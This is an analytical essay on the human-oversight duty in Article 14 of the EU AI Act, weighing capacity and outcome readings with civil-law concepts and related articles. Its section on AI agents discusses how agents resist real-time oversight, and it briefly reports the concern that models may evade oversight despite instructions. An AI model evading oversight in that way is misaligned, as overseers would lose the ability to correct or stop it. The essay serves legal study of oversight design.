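# Human oversight requirements in AI law: guaranteed outcomes or a capacity for oversight?

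## What a legal duty of human oversight can promise

In AI law, human oversight means arrangements by which people monitor an AI system in use and can correct, disregard or stop it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires such oversight for the systems it regulates most strictly, and data protection law contains related rules. The overseer is the individual an organisation assigns to the task, such as a recruiter who checks a program's ranking of job applicants.

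People can disagree about what such rules guarantee. Suppose the program ranks a qualified applicant last because of a gap in her employment history, and the recruiter misses the error despite having every means of noticing it. Oversight has failed, but whether anyone has broken the law depends on what the law required them to achieve. Civil law lawyers have had terms for these different kinds of obligation for a century.

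### Obligations of result and of means

A person breaches an obligation of result if the promised result does not occur, however much care they took. The usual example is a carrier of goods. *Le point sur les obligations de moyens et de résultat* (Colson, 2024) cites Belgian provisions that make a carrier liable if goods do not arrive within the agreed time, with exceptions only for chance events and force majeure (an outside event beyond the carrier's control). A person fulfils an obligation of means by making a proper effort, even if the hoped-for result does not occur. For example, a doctor must treat a patient with care but does not guarantee a cure, because a cure is never certain.

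The distinction determines who has to prove what in court. If a crate never arrives, the customer has to prove only that, and the carrier must then prove an outside cause. A patient who did not recover has to prove that the doctor fell short of what a prudent and reasonable person would have done. The distinction also determines who bears the loss when nobody can establish how the damage happened. This matters for AI because, as the European Commission's *AI Act* overview points out, it is often impossible to find out why a system produced a particular decision.

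The French jurist René Demogue drew the distinction in a 1925 treatise. Later scholars used it to reconcile two articles of the Napoleonic Code. One excused a debtor who had been diligent, while the other excused only a debtor who could prove an outside cause. Belgium wrote the distinction into its Civil Code with effect from 2023. UNIDROIT (2004), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules of private law, draws nearly the same distinction in its principles for international commercial contracts, between a "duty to achieve a specific result" and a "duty of best efforts".

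One person can owe both a duty of best efforts and a duty to achieve a specific result. In UNIDROIT's example, a repair firm owes best efforts on the general quality of the repair but must achieve a specific result in replacing certain spare parts. In Colson's medical example, a doctor owes only careful treatment in general but has a duty of result to operate on the correct knee, because chance plays little part in that. Belgian courts and scholars also recognise intermediate duties. Under an "attenuated" obligation of result, for example, a debtor who fails to achieve the result is liable unless they prove they were not at fault.

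Courts classify a duty first by the words the legislature or the parties chose. If the words do not settle the question, UNIDROIT points to the price, the degree of risk, and the other party's influence over performance. A seller who promises twenty tons of steel on 30 June guarantees delivery, but a space agency with a 22% failure rate on past launches does not guarantee that a satellite will reach orbit.

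The criterion of influence applies best to AI oversight. UNIDROIT gives the example of a company that trains a customer's engineers in a new chemical process. The company cannot promise that the customer will master the process, since that depends on whether the engineers turn up and how competent and attentive they are. The developer of an AI system is in much the same position with the organisation that uses it. The developer can build and explain the controls, but it usually does not choose, train or pay the overseer.

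These are concepts of private law, and the AI Act does not use them, but they apply reasonably well in other settings. Colson reports that a Brussels court held in 2017 that the Belgian state's duty to provide a trial within a reasonable time is an obligation of result, while a Liège court treated a hospital's duty to let people move about safely on its premises as an obligation of means.

EU legislation shifts between the two kinds of duty as well, without naming them. The clearest recent case is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its preamble describes the Act's old rule on AI literacy as an obligation to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of knowledge. The new rule requires only measures to support the development of that knowledge. (The old text already contained the words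 "to their best extent", so it was never a pure guarantee.)

The same preamble is much more demanding about AI systems that could foreseeably generate intimate images of people without their consent. It treats a provider's safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so effort alone is not enough. The legislature can evidently require a demonstrated effect when it wants one, which is a minor reason not to read the same requirement into provisions that do not state it.

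### Four things an oversight law might promise

A duty's strictness is separate from its subject. A law on human oversight could have any of at least four subjects.

A legal duty of human oversight could promise that harm will not happen. A job applicant rejected with the help of a screening program would then have a case as soon as she showed that she lost the interview because of the program's mistake. The duty could instead promise that a person will take a given step, such as reading every application before a rejection goes out. Her case would then fail if the recruiter read her application, however badly, and succeed if nobody read it, even if the rejection was correct.

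A law could instead promise that the overseer is able to intervene. The recruiter would have to understand what the program does poorly, see enough of the application to spot an error, and have the power to overrule the ranking. The inquiry would focus on the screen, the instructions and the recruiter's authority, and the applicant might lose the case even if the recruiter missed something obvious. The least demanding law would promise only an effort to arrange oversight. An employer who had planned sensibly would comply even if the arrangement failed.

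Any of these can be strict, and a law can be strict about one without covering another. It may require the developer of an AI system to deliver a system that people can effectively oversee, without requiring the outcome to be harmless. If the stop control does not work, careful engineering is no defence. If it works but the overseer fails to press it, the developer has still met its duty, much as a car maker must supply working brakes but does not have to ensure that the driver uses them in time.

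Compliance with a rule about a human step can also depend on whether the step was taken rather than whether the result was right. If the law requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, an organisation that acts after one check breaks the rule even when the match is right, but it may comply if two competent people separately confirm a false match.

The text of Article 14 of the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces it, has material for several of these promises. It requires a system that people can effectively oversee, states an aim of preventing or minimising risks, and adds a two-person check for certain biometric systems. This makes two general readings possible:

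- On the **capacity reading**, an organisation meets an oversight requirement when it has put overseers in a position to oversee effectively.
- On the **outcome reading**, it meets the requirement only if oversight in fact reduces errors or harm.

The outcome reading could be satisfied if fewer wrong decisions get through than if the same system ran unsupervised, even if some harm still occurs. On this reading, a poor record is itself a breach. On the capacity reading, a poor record is only evidence of one. If trained overseers keep missing a kind of error that the developer knew about, that is some evidence that nobody put them in a position to catch it. The developer can answer this evidence by showing that the overseers had what they needed and neglected to use it.

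### The AI Act as product safety law

The EU legislature modelled much of the AI Act on its laws for products such as medical devices and lifts. The Act bans a few practices, applies its strictest product requirements to high-risk AI systems, and leaves most AI systems largely alone. A system is high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Annex I lists existing product laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

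Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system under its own authority in a professional context, has fewer duties. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, the provider must make it meet broadly worded requirements of the kind product lawyers call essential requirements. When it proposed the Omnibus, the European Commission summarised them as data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The provider must then show that the system meets them in a conformity assessment, which it carries out itself or with a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the purpose. European standards bodies set out the technical detail in harmonised standards, which they draft at the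 Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a standard, a product that follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers.

A product requirement usually describes a property that the system must have when it leaves the provider's hands, and an assessor must be able to check it before customers have used the system. An overseer's ability to halt the system is such a property. A reduction in wrongful rejections fits this form less well because it depends on people the provider has never met, although the provider could test for it in trials with representative users. Treating oversight as a product requirement therefore supports the capacity reading, but it does not settle the question, because the Act also has rules on monitoring after sale and on what deployers do.

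### When the rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved their start dates from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council attributed the change partly to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

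If a provider launched a high-risk system before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A recruitment tool that a private employer bought in 2026 could therefore run for years without Article 14 applying to it.

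No court has ruled on Article 14, and none could have enforced it yet. The Commission's guidelines on the Act are to cover the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of deployers. National authorities will give them weight, but the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the text means.

### How the Court of Justice interprets a provision

The Court of Justice looks at a provision's wording, context and purpose. *To Say What the Law of the EU Is* (Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons, 2013), a lecture co-written by Koen Lenaerts, then the Court's Vice-President, sets out this method. The treaties do not rank the methods for interpreting EU legislation, and the main guidance comes from the Court's own 1982 judgment in *CILFIT*.

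Interpreting the *wording* requires comparing the EU's 24 official language versions, because all are equally authentic. EU law also has its own terminology, so a national court cannot assume that a word has the same meaning as in domestic law. This is one reason why the Belgian or French classification of a duty cannot settle what the AI Act requires. *Context* means the rest of the act and EU law as a whole. *Purpose* means the objectives of the provision, which the Court often infers from the scheme of the act.

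Purposive interpretation includes the principle of *effet utile*, or practical effect, under which the Court prefers the possible reading that best preserves the rule's effectiveness. But according to Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons, the Court may not use context or purpose to call clear and precise wording into question. Legal certainty and respect for the legislature's role require this limit.

The limit is less strict in practice than it looks. In *Kalfelis* (1988), which they also discuss, the Court dealt with a rule that let a claimant sue several defendants together in the home court of any one of them. The rule's wording required no link between the claims, but the Court required one because otherwise a claimant could add a defendant merely to take another out of their home courts. Whether wording is clear enough to settle a question seems to be partly a matter of judgment.

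These methods support different readings of human oversight requirements. Wording about what people *can* do favours the capacity reading, while a stated purpose of reducing risk gives some support to the outcome reading. The need to give the law practical effect probably rules out the weakest capacity reading, under which a provider could comply by fitting a stop button that no overseer could know when to press. This does not mean that the provider must guarantee results, because a rule that secures a real ability to intervene already has a practical effect.

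Legal certainty is another reason for caution. Breaching the Act can bring heavy fines, and Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons observe that the Court stays close to the text where predictability matters most. But they mainly have criminal law in mind, so their point applies less strongly to the administrative fines a provider would usually face.

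## Article 14 of the AI Act: what the provider must make possible

The first four paragraphs of Article 14 describe what the provider of a high-risk AI system must deliver, and the fifth adds the two-person check for certain biometric systems. The choice between the capacity reading and the outcome reading depends largely on a few phrases in the first four.

### Paragraphs 1 to 3

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system so that it "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" (human beings rather than companies) while it is in use. The provider must deliver a system with this property, rather than merely try to achieve it or take measures towards it. In private law terms, this looks like an obligation of result, but the required result is only that effective human oversight is possible.

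The word "effectively" sets a standard for the oversight that must be possible. A screen on which thousands of decisions scroll past lets someone watch the system, but hardly lets them oversee it effectively. Oversight must also be possible while the system is in use, so a system that the provider's engineers can supervise in a laboratory but customers cannot supervise at work does not comply.

Paragraph 2 states the purpose of human oversight, which "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. The paragraph assigns this aim to human oversight rather than to the provider, and the word "minimise" implies that some risk will remain. It refers in particular to risks that persist after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements.

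Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that much of the literature justifies human oversight as a protection of human autonomy, whereas Article 14 mentions only the reduction of risks. Almost any human decision, however bad, would serve autonomy. Reducing risk is a more demanding purpose, and it gives a court a standard for interpreting the word "effectively".

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that are "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which can make the duty lighter or heavier. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law-firm article from In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides on employees' pay rises. The overseer might check only that the decisions as a whole keep to a set level of parity, without reviewing individual ones. That would not be enough for a system that guides a surgeon's instruments.

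Paragraph 3 then provides that the measures "shall be ensured" in one or both of two ways. The provider can build them into the system "when technically feasible", or it can identify measures for the deployer to carry out. "Ensured" therefore applies to the measures, not to safe outcomes. The feasibility exception covers only the first route. A provider that cannot build a safeguard into the system may specify one for the deployer instead, but nothing in paragraph 3 excuses a provider that can do neither, and paragraph 1 has no feasibility exception.

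### The five abilities in paragraph 4

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. The example of the recruiter who checks a program's ranking of job applicants illustrates the first four.

- Point (a) is the ability to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation. The recruiter learns from the instructions that the program handles career gaps poorly, and a chart shows her that older applicants have dropped down the rankings since the last update.
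- Point (b) is the ability to remain aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a machine's output. Before she confirms a batch of rejections, the screen reminds her that people often accept rankings without checking them.
- Point (c) is the ability to interpret the output correctly. When the program gives an applicant a score of 70, she can tell that he ranks above 70% of the others, and does not take it for a 70% chance that he will do well in the job.
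- Point (d) is the ability to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She can interview the applicant whom the program ranked last.
- Point (e) is the ability to intervene in the system's operation or to stop it so that it halts in a safe state. A surgeon who stops a surgical robot needs the arm to hold still or withdraw slowly, because an arm that went limp inside the patient could do more damage than one that kept moving.

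Corrêa and her co-authors sort these into abilities to understand and abilities to act. Point (a) falls into both groups, because they count monitoring the system as acting. The two kinds of ability depend on each other. For example, a good explanation is of little use to someone with no power to act on it.

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" mean that not every system needs all five abilities in full. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that which abilities apply, and how, depends on the individual case. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) bases this on the provider's risk assessment. On its account, a person has to approve an action in advance only if the residual risk would otherwise be unacceptable, for example because the action is irreversible. For other actions, a review afterwards may be enough.

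This flexibility is limited because the qualifying words appear in paragraph 4, not in paragraph 1. The five abilities exist "for the purpose of implementing" the earlier paragraphs. A provider may therefore adapt the list to its product, but the remaining abilities must still amount to effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues likewise expect courts to examine whether a given design meets paragraph 1's overarching requirement of effectiveness.

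### The 2021 proposal, the final text and recital 73

The phrase "can be effectively overseen" was already in the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, and paragraphs 1 and 2 changed very little afterwards. The legislature made more changes to paragraphs 3 and 4.

| Provision | 2021 proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 3 | "Human oversight shall be ensured" through measures of two types | "Oversight measures" must be commensurate with risk, autonomy and context, and "shall be ensured" |
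| Paragraph 4, opening | The measures must enable overseers, "as appropriate to the circumstances" | The provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" |
| Point (a) | "Fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations | "Properly understand" its "relevant" capacities and limitations |
| Point (e) | Intervene or stop the system | Intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state |

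Most of these changes made the duty easier to meet. Nobody fully understands a large neural network, so the original point (a) may have been impossible to satisfy. The change to paragraph 3 is the most relevant here, because a duty to ensure human oversight could have made the provider responsible for whether oversight takes place, while a duty to ensure oversight measures concerns what the provider supplies. The addition to point (e), however, made the duty stricter.

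The drafting history therefore gives only weak support to the capacity reading, because negotiators may have changed the words for other reasons. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) report in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the legislative discussions also included shifting a significant part of oversight to deployers, but the final Article 14 still addresses the provider. The Commission's proposal stated only in a recital that overseers must have the necessary competence, as Sterz and colleagues note, but Article 26 of the Act now makes ensuring this a binding duty of deployers.

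Recitals explain a law's provisions but are not binding. Recital 73, which accompanies Article 14, says that people should be able to oversee how a high-risk system functions, make sure it is used as intended, and address its impacts over its lifecycle. Where appropriate, the provider's measures should "guarantee" that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. The system should also include, as appropriate, mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene to avoid negative consequences.

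"Guarantee" is the strongest word in either text, and the recital applies it to features of the system and to the overseers' qualifications. The recital mentions avoiding negative consequences only as the reason for giving the overseer guidance. But it also makes it hard to argue that a bare set of controls is enough, because an overseer needs help knowing when to use them.

### The case for the capacity reading

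The main argument for the capacity reading is the wording of Article 14. Paragraph 1 is about what people can do, paragraph 4 is about what the system enables them to do, and paragraph 2 sets an aim. The European Commission similarly writes, in a summary without legal force on its Article 14 page, that providers must design systems "to allow human oversight" and that people must be able to monitor, interpret and override them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties for failed oversight, argues that Article 14 does not require a human to be present but "requires that a human be able to override".

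That goes a little too far, since an override is useless if nobody is in a position to notice when it is needed. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a more careful version, defining an overseer as someone who can intervene without taking part in every decision. A person who approves every output without thinking provides no meaningful oversight, while a person who monitors the system properly and steps in occasionally may provide a good deal. On this view, a system can be "effectively overseen" without a human taking part in every decision, but a human's presence alone is not enough.

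A second argument against making the provider guarantee how overseers perform is that the provider is absent when people use the system. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the provider makes most of the decisions about oversight measures but lacks some of the deployer's information about the context of use, and that the Act does not oblige the two to cooperate. This strengthens the argument from UNIDROIT's criterion of influence, which already counts against such a guarantee.

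Proportionality gives only limited support to the view that Article 14 requires a capacity for oversight rather than guaranteed outcomes. Paragraphs 3 and 4 scale the duty to the circumstances, which fits well with a duty to supply suitable tools. But a legislature could also scale a duty to guarantee outcomes, for instance by tolerating more errors where less is at stake.

### Does "effectively" make effectiveness the legal test?

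Laux and Ruschemeier defend a stricter reading. They develop it for point (b), on automation bias, but apply it to the whole of Article 14. They begin with the objection they expect, which is that the provider only has to *enable* awareness and so is not responsible for whether overseers actually become aware. On that view, a warning in the manual would be enough.

They reject this because they read Article 14 as explicitly requiring human oversight to be effective, which makes effectiveness the legal standard. They argue that this requirement is meaningless if nobody has to check whether a measure achieves its goal. They conclude that automation bias, if it occurs, could be evidence that a provider has failed in its duty, and that providers should adopt proportionate measures based on current research.

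The principle of practical effect supports them. If a warning that nobody reads satisfied Article 14, the word "effectively" would add nothing. Their argument also fits the provision's purpose, because a measure that does not influence what overseers do cannot reduce risk.

The argument is weakest where it derives the test from the text. Paragraph 1 requires that people *can* effectively oversee the system, not that their oversight be effective. The difference matters because, on Laux and Ruschemeier's own account, automation bias has causes that the provider cannot fully control. They list the user's tiredness, training and workload and the social environment. The provider clearly controls the design of the system, the interface and the content of the instructions.

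They also conclude only that biased decisions *could serve as evidence* of a breach, which is a weaker claim than the outcome reading and is consistent with the capacity reading. Whether people can effectively oversee a system depends on how they behave, so the provider cannot establish this from its design documents alone. It has to check whether the measures work for the kind of people who will use them. The objection about the word "can" therefore rules out a duty to guarantee that overseers perform well, but not this duty to check.

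### What makes oversight effective

None of this settles what "effective" means, and the Act does not define it. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They propose that someone is effective in overseeing a system if and only if they meet four conditions:

- They have causal power, so that they can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives only the appearance of this.
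- They have epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to see the risk and what would avert it. They do not need perfect knowledge.
- They have self-control, so that they can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may lose it because the job is so dull that no normal person could stay attentive.
- They have fitting intentions, which means that they want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system may have all the other three and use them to make the results worse.

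The first three conditions together are the paper's conditions for moral responsibility, so it defines an effective overseer as a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and an overseer counts as effective if they are effective enough for the context, though the paper does not specify how much is enough.

They compare their conditions with paragraph 4 and find that points (d) and (e) reflect causal power and self-control, points (a) and (c) reflect epistemic access, and point (b) reflects both epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the text. They also use their conditions to find gaps. For example, understanding a system's input can matter as much as understanding its output, but paragraph 4 does not mention input. They describe the paragraph as a loose collection of items that negotiators found useful,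 some very concrete and others vague.

These four conditions describe an effective overseer, and a provider cannot guarantee one. An interface cannot give a hostile overseer good intentions, and an overseer who does not look at the screen may lack epistemic access even if everything she needs is on it. Defining the provider's duty by these conditions would in effect bring back the outcome reading. They work better as a list of what the system must not prevent and should, as far as design can, help to secure. Sterz and colleagues interpret paragraph 1 in roughly this way, as a minimum threshold that requires the oversight measures to be *capable* of achieving their aim of reducing risk.

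Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, gives a more recent account in a chapter on Article 14 in a commentary published in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she organises the requirements for effective oversight around the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system and their working environment. Authority fits best with points (d) and (e) of paragraph 4, and comprehension with (a) and (c). Environment has the weakest basis in that paragraph. The provider shapes part of the environment through the interface, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer must handle in an hour.

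Fink's chapter warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. In a podcast about the same research, Fink said that people are not very good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but that they can listen to those affected. Fink thinks civil servants are set up to fail when they are formally accountable for a decision but lack the time or knowledge to influence it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports Fink's related worry that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

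The provider's duty matters whether Article 14 requires guaranteed outcomes or only a capacity for oversight. If Article 14 required only controls that look usable, the provider could comply without making oversight possible and leave the overseer to take the blame.

### A strict duty to deliver a tested capacity

A middle position lies between a duty to supply controls and a duty to guarantee results. Under this position, the provider has a strict duty to deliver a system that people can actually oversee effectively, and must have tested that they can, but does not guarantee that every outcome will be harmless.

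Suppose the provider of the recruitment program asks thirty recruiters to review a hundred rankings each, ten of which contain a planted error. The instructions are clear and the override works, but the typical recruiter finds one error. Under the middle position, the provider has not complied, even if it has supplied every feature on the list, because ordinary recruiters evidently cannot oversee this system effectively. Now suppose the typical recruiter finds eight errors, but a customer later gives its own recruiter ten seconds per application, so she finds none. The provider has met its obligation as long as it made clear how much time the task needs, and the customer is responsible for the failure.

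The trial measures outcomes under stated conditions, before the sale, as evidence of what the system allows people to do. It does not guarantee those outcomes in use, just as measuring a car's stopping distance does not guarantee that nobody will crash.

Proposals for checking compliance vary in scope. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists several methods, including confirming that an operator can take control of the system at any time and assessing whether operators can supervise it and intervene. The first mainly tests the system, while the second would be hard to do without involving people.

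Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of ways to test compliance. At one end, an auditor uses a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. This is cheap, but a system can pass without anyone knowing whether oversight works. At the other end, researchers record whether overseers who monitor the system for a set time notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. This produces evidence of whether oversight works, but it needs specialists and money, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, for instance by running a study when the checklist result is unclear.

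They also identify problems that a trial does not solve. It is unclear how often a provider should repeat the trial, for example after an update. Some errors have no agreed right answer, since people define fairness in several ways that cannot all be satisfied at once. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a provider can always justify its choices afterwards.

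The main weakness of the middle position is that the Act does not specify how many errors the recruiters would have to find. Article 14 does not mention user trials either, so the duty to test is an inference from the word "effectively" and from the provider's duty to show that its system conforms. A provider of a simple, low-stakes system could reasonably argue that a full experiment would be disproportionate and that existing research on similar interfaces is enough.

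Even so, the middle position seems to fit the text better than either alternative. Under it, "can" and "effectively" each have a distinct function, and the provider is responsible only for things it can influence. Risk reduction is the standard for judging the capacity for oversight, but the aim in paragraph 2 does not become a guarantee. Laux and Ruschemeier would probably want more than this on automation bias, but they would differ over how much evidence a provider needs.

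### The objection from AI agents

The five abilities depend on a person being able to follow what a system is doing. This is in doubt for AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14(4) presupposes that overseers can make sense of a system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. The paper argues that this form of control is difficult to establish over agents in practice.

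They give practical reasons. Agents may act at superhuman speed and scale, and may interact with one another. A shutdown mechanism triggered by certain events requires someone to specify those events in advance, which is hard when an agent meets new situations. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once it has sent emails or moved money. The provider may also know too little about the underlying model, which another company often supplies, to explain its behaviour to overseers. Close supervision also removes much of the reason for using an agent.

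The objection covers only some agents, because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Many agents will not be high-risk, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, but an agent that runs a company's recruitment would be.

One reply is to restrict what the agent can do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends constraints outside the model, because training may have taught the model to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid this. For example, an agent that summarises emails should have technical access only to read them. An agent would also have to wait for a person to confirm a high-impact action, while the parts of its task that do not depend on that action continue. These measures address the worry about irreversible actions fairly well and the worry about speed to some extent. But the paper concedes that no existing infrastructure can determine how much oversight each action needs.

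Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give a more ambitious reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They accept that people cannot usefully check each of an agent's actions, and propose moving much of the oversight to before and after it acts. The person in charge first sets the rules, values and limits that the agent must respect, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. Afterwards she reads the record of what it did and revises the rules. In their example, a professor's email agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If its records show that it has been declining a student's requests for supervision, the professor changes its priorities.

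They match this scheme to paragraph 4. Records that people can inspect support point (a), and rules expressed as reasons help people interpret output under point (c). The ability to revise the rules, combined with tripwires that hand control back to a person, supports points (d) and (e).

The match is only partial. Point (d) concerns the power to override the system "in any particular situation", and rules set in advance provide this only if the tripwires catch the situations that matter. If they miss one, improving the rule afterwards does little for a student who has already lost a term of supervision. The proposal is also designed for a single person in charge of an agent. Baum and colleagues say it would need further work to cover cases where an institution is in charge or where several agents negotiate with each other. Deployers of high-risk systems are usually institutions.

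Their scheme requires systems whose rules people can inspect, modify and express as reasons. The record of deployed agents suggests to them that current systems do not meet these conditions in any demanding sense. They conclude that deployment of a high-risk agent should wait if effective oversight depends on these conditions and nobody can yet satisfy them.

The text of Article 14 supports that conclusion. Paragraph 3 ties the oversight measures to the system's level of autonomy, so a more autonomous agent would normally call for more oversight. This weighs against the argument a provider might make that "as appropriate and proportionate" allows weaker oversight where strong oversight is impractical. The objection from agents therefore raises a serious question about whether some products can comply, but it gives little reason to read the duty more leniently.

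## Reading Article 14 together with the rest of the AI Act

Article 14 does not specify how many errors overseers must be able to catch, who checks that they can, or what an employer must do once it has bought the system. Other articles of the AI Act partly answer these questions. Most of those articles apply to the recruitment program from the earlier examples at some point between its design and a rejected applicant's complaint. The program's developer is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer.

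### Whether the program is high-risk at all

Article 14 applies only if the program is high-risk. Annex III lists recruitment, which covers CV filtering and candidate evaluation, as a law-firm briefing, McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, points out. But Article 6(3) contains an exemption. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider has to show that the system's task fits at least one of four descriptions:

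- It is a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment that Annex III covers.

A system that profiles people remains high-risk even if its task fits one of these.

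Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Classification depends on what the system is for, and a CV-ranking program has the same purpose even if a recruiter makes every decision. A provider therefore cannot rely on the recruiter's role alone to argue that the ranking has no material influence. The type and degree of human involvement can still help to show that, for example, a task is merely preparatory.

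This seems right. If having a reviewer took a system out of the high-risk class, a provider could avoid Article 14 by doing roughly what it requires. It would also mean assuming that the reviewer makes the system safe, when the high-risk rules are meant to make the provider show that.

The exemption is unlikely to help the provider of the recruitment program in any case, because the program scores applicants. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, and scoring applicants fits that definition. A tool that only converts CVs into a common layout is more likely to qualify. Splitting the ranking program into separate modules would not help the provider either, because the draft guidelines treat modules as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.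 The guidelines treat AI agents that work together the same way.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, so authorities can find the providers that have exempted themselves. *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission had wanted to drop the registration duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it with simplified content.

According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July and the European Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have published neither that version nor its promised separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements, so providers still have no official guidance on what "effectively" means in Article 14.

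### Oversight for the risks that design leaves

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then, where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

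This order explains why Article 14(2) directs human oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. If the provider discovers that its program marks applicants down for career gaps, and retraining would remove the fault, Article 9 calls for retraining the program rather than leaving the fault in place and warning recruiters about it. Oversight is better suited to cases that nobody could have listed in advance. For example, a recruiter may see at once that an applicant who learned logistics by running a refugee camp is qualified, even though her CV resembles nothing in the training data.

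Articles 9 and 14 are slightly circular. Article 14(2) refers to risks that remain after the section's other requirements are applied, and those requirements include Article 9, which also deals with remaining risks. The most sensible solution is to treat oversight as one of the measures the provider relies on under Article 9. Article 9(4) supports this, because it requires providers to consider how the section's requirements work in combination. On this view, the recruiter faces the errors that good design has not removed, and the provider then judges under Article 9 whether the risk that remains after her review is acceptable.

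### Does Article 9 bring in an outcome test?

Article 9(5) requires providers to take measures so that the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider that relies on recruiters to reduce the risk therefore has to estimate how many errors they will catch.

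Suppose the program wrongly ranks 40 of every 1,000 applicants too low. If recruiters catch 30 of these errors, ten qualified people lose their chance; if they catch only four, 36 do. A provider that considers ten acceptable, but not 36, needs some reason to believe that recruiters will catch 30. Article 14 does not require an estimate of how many errors recruiters will catch, so Article 9 adds something to it.

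Article 9 also gives the duty to test a stronger legal basis, because Article 9(6) requires tests to ensure that the system complies with the whole section, which includes Article 14. Under Article 9(8), the provider must test the system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider must therefore choose a pass mark before seeing the results.

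The Act does not set that pass mark or require recruiters to take part in the tests. A provider could argue that the drafters had the model's performance in mind, since the same paragraph requires the system to perform consistently. That is a fair point about the drafters' focus, but a test without people can show little about whether people can oversee the system.

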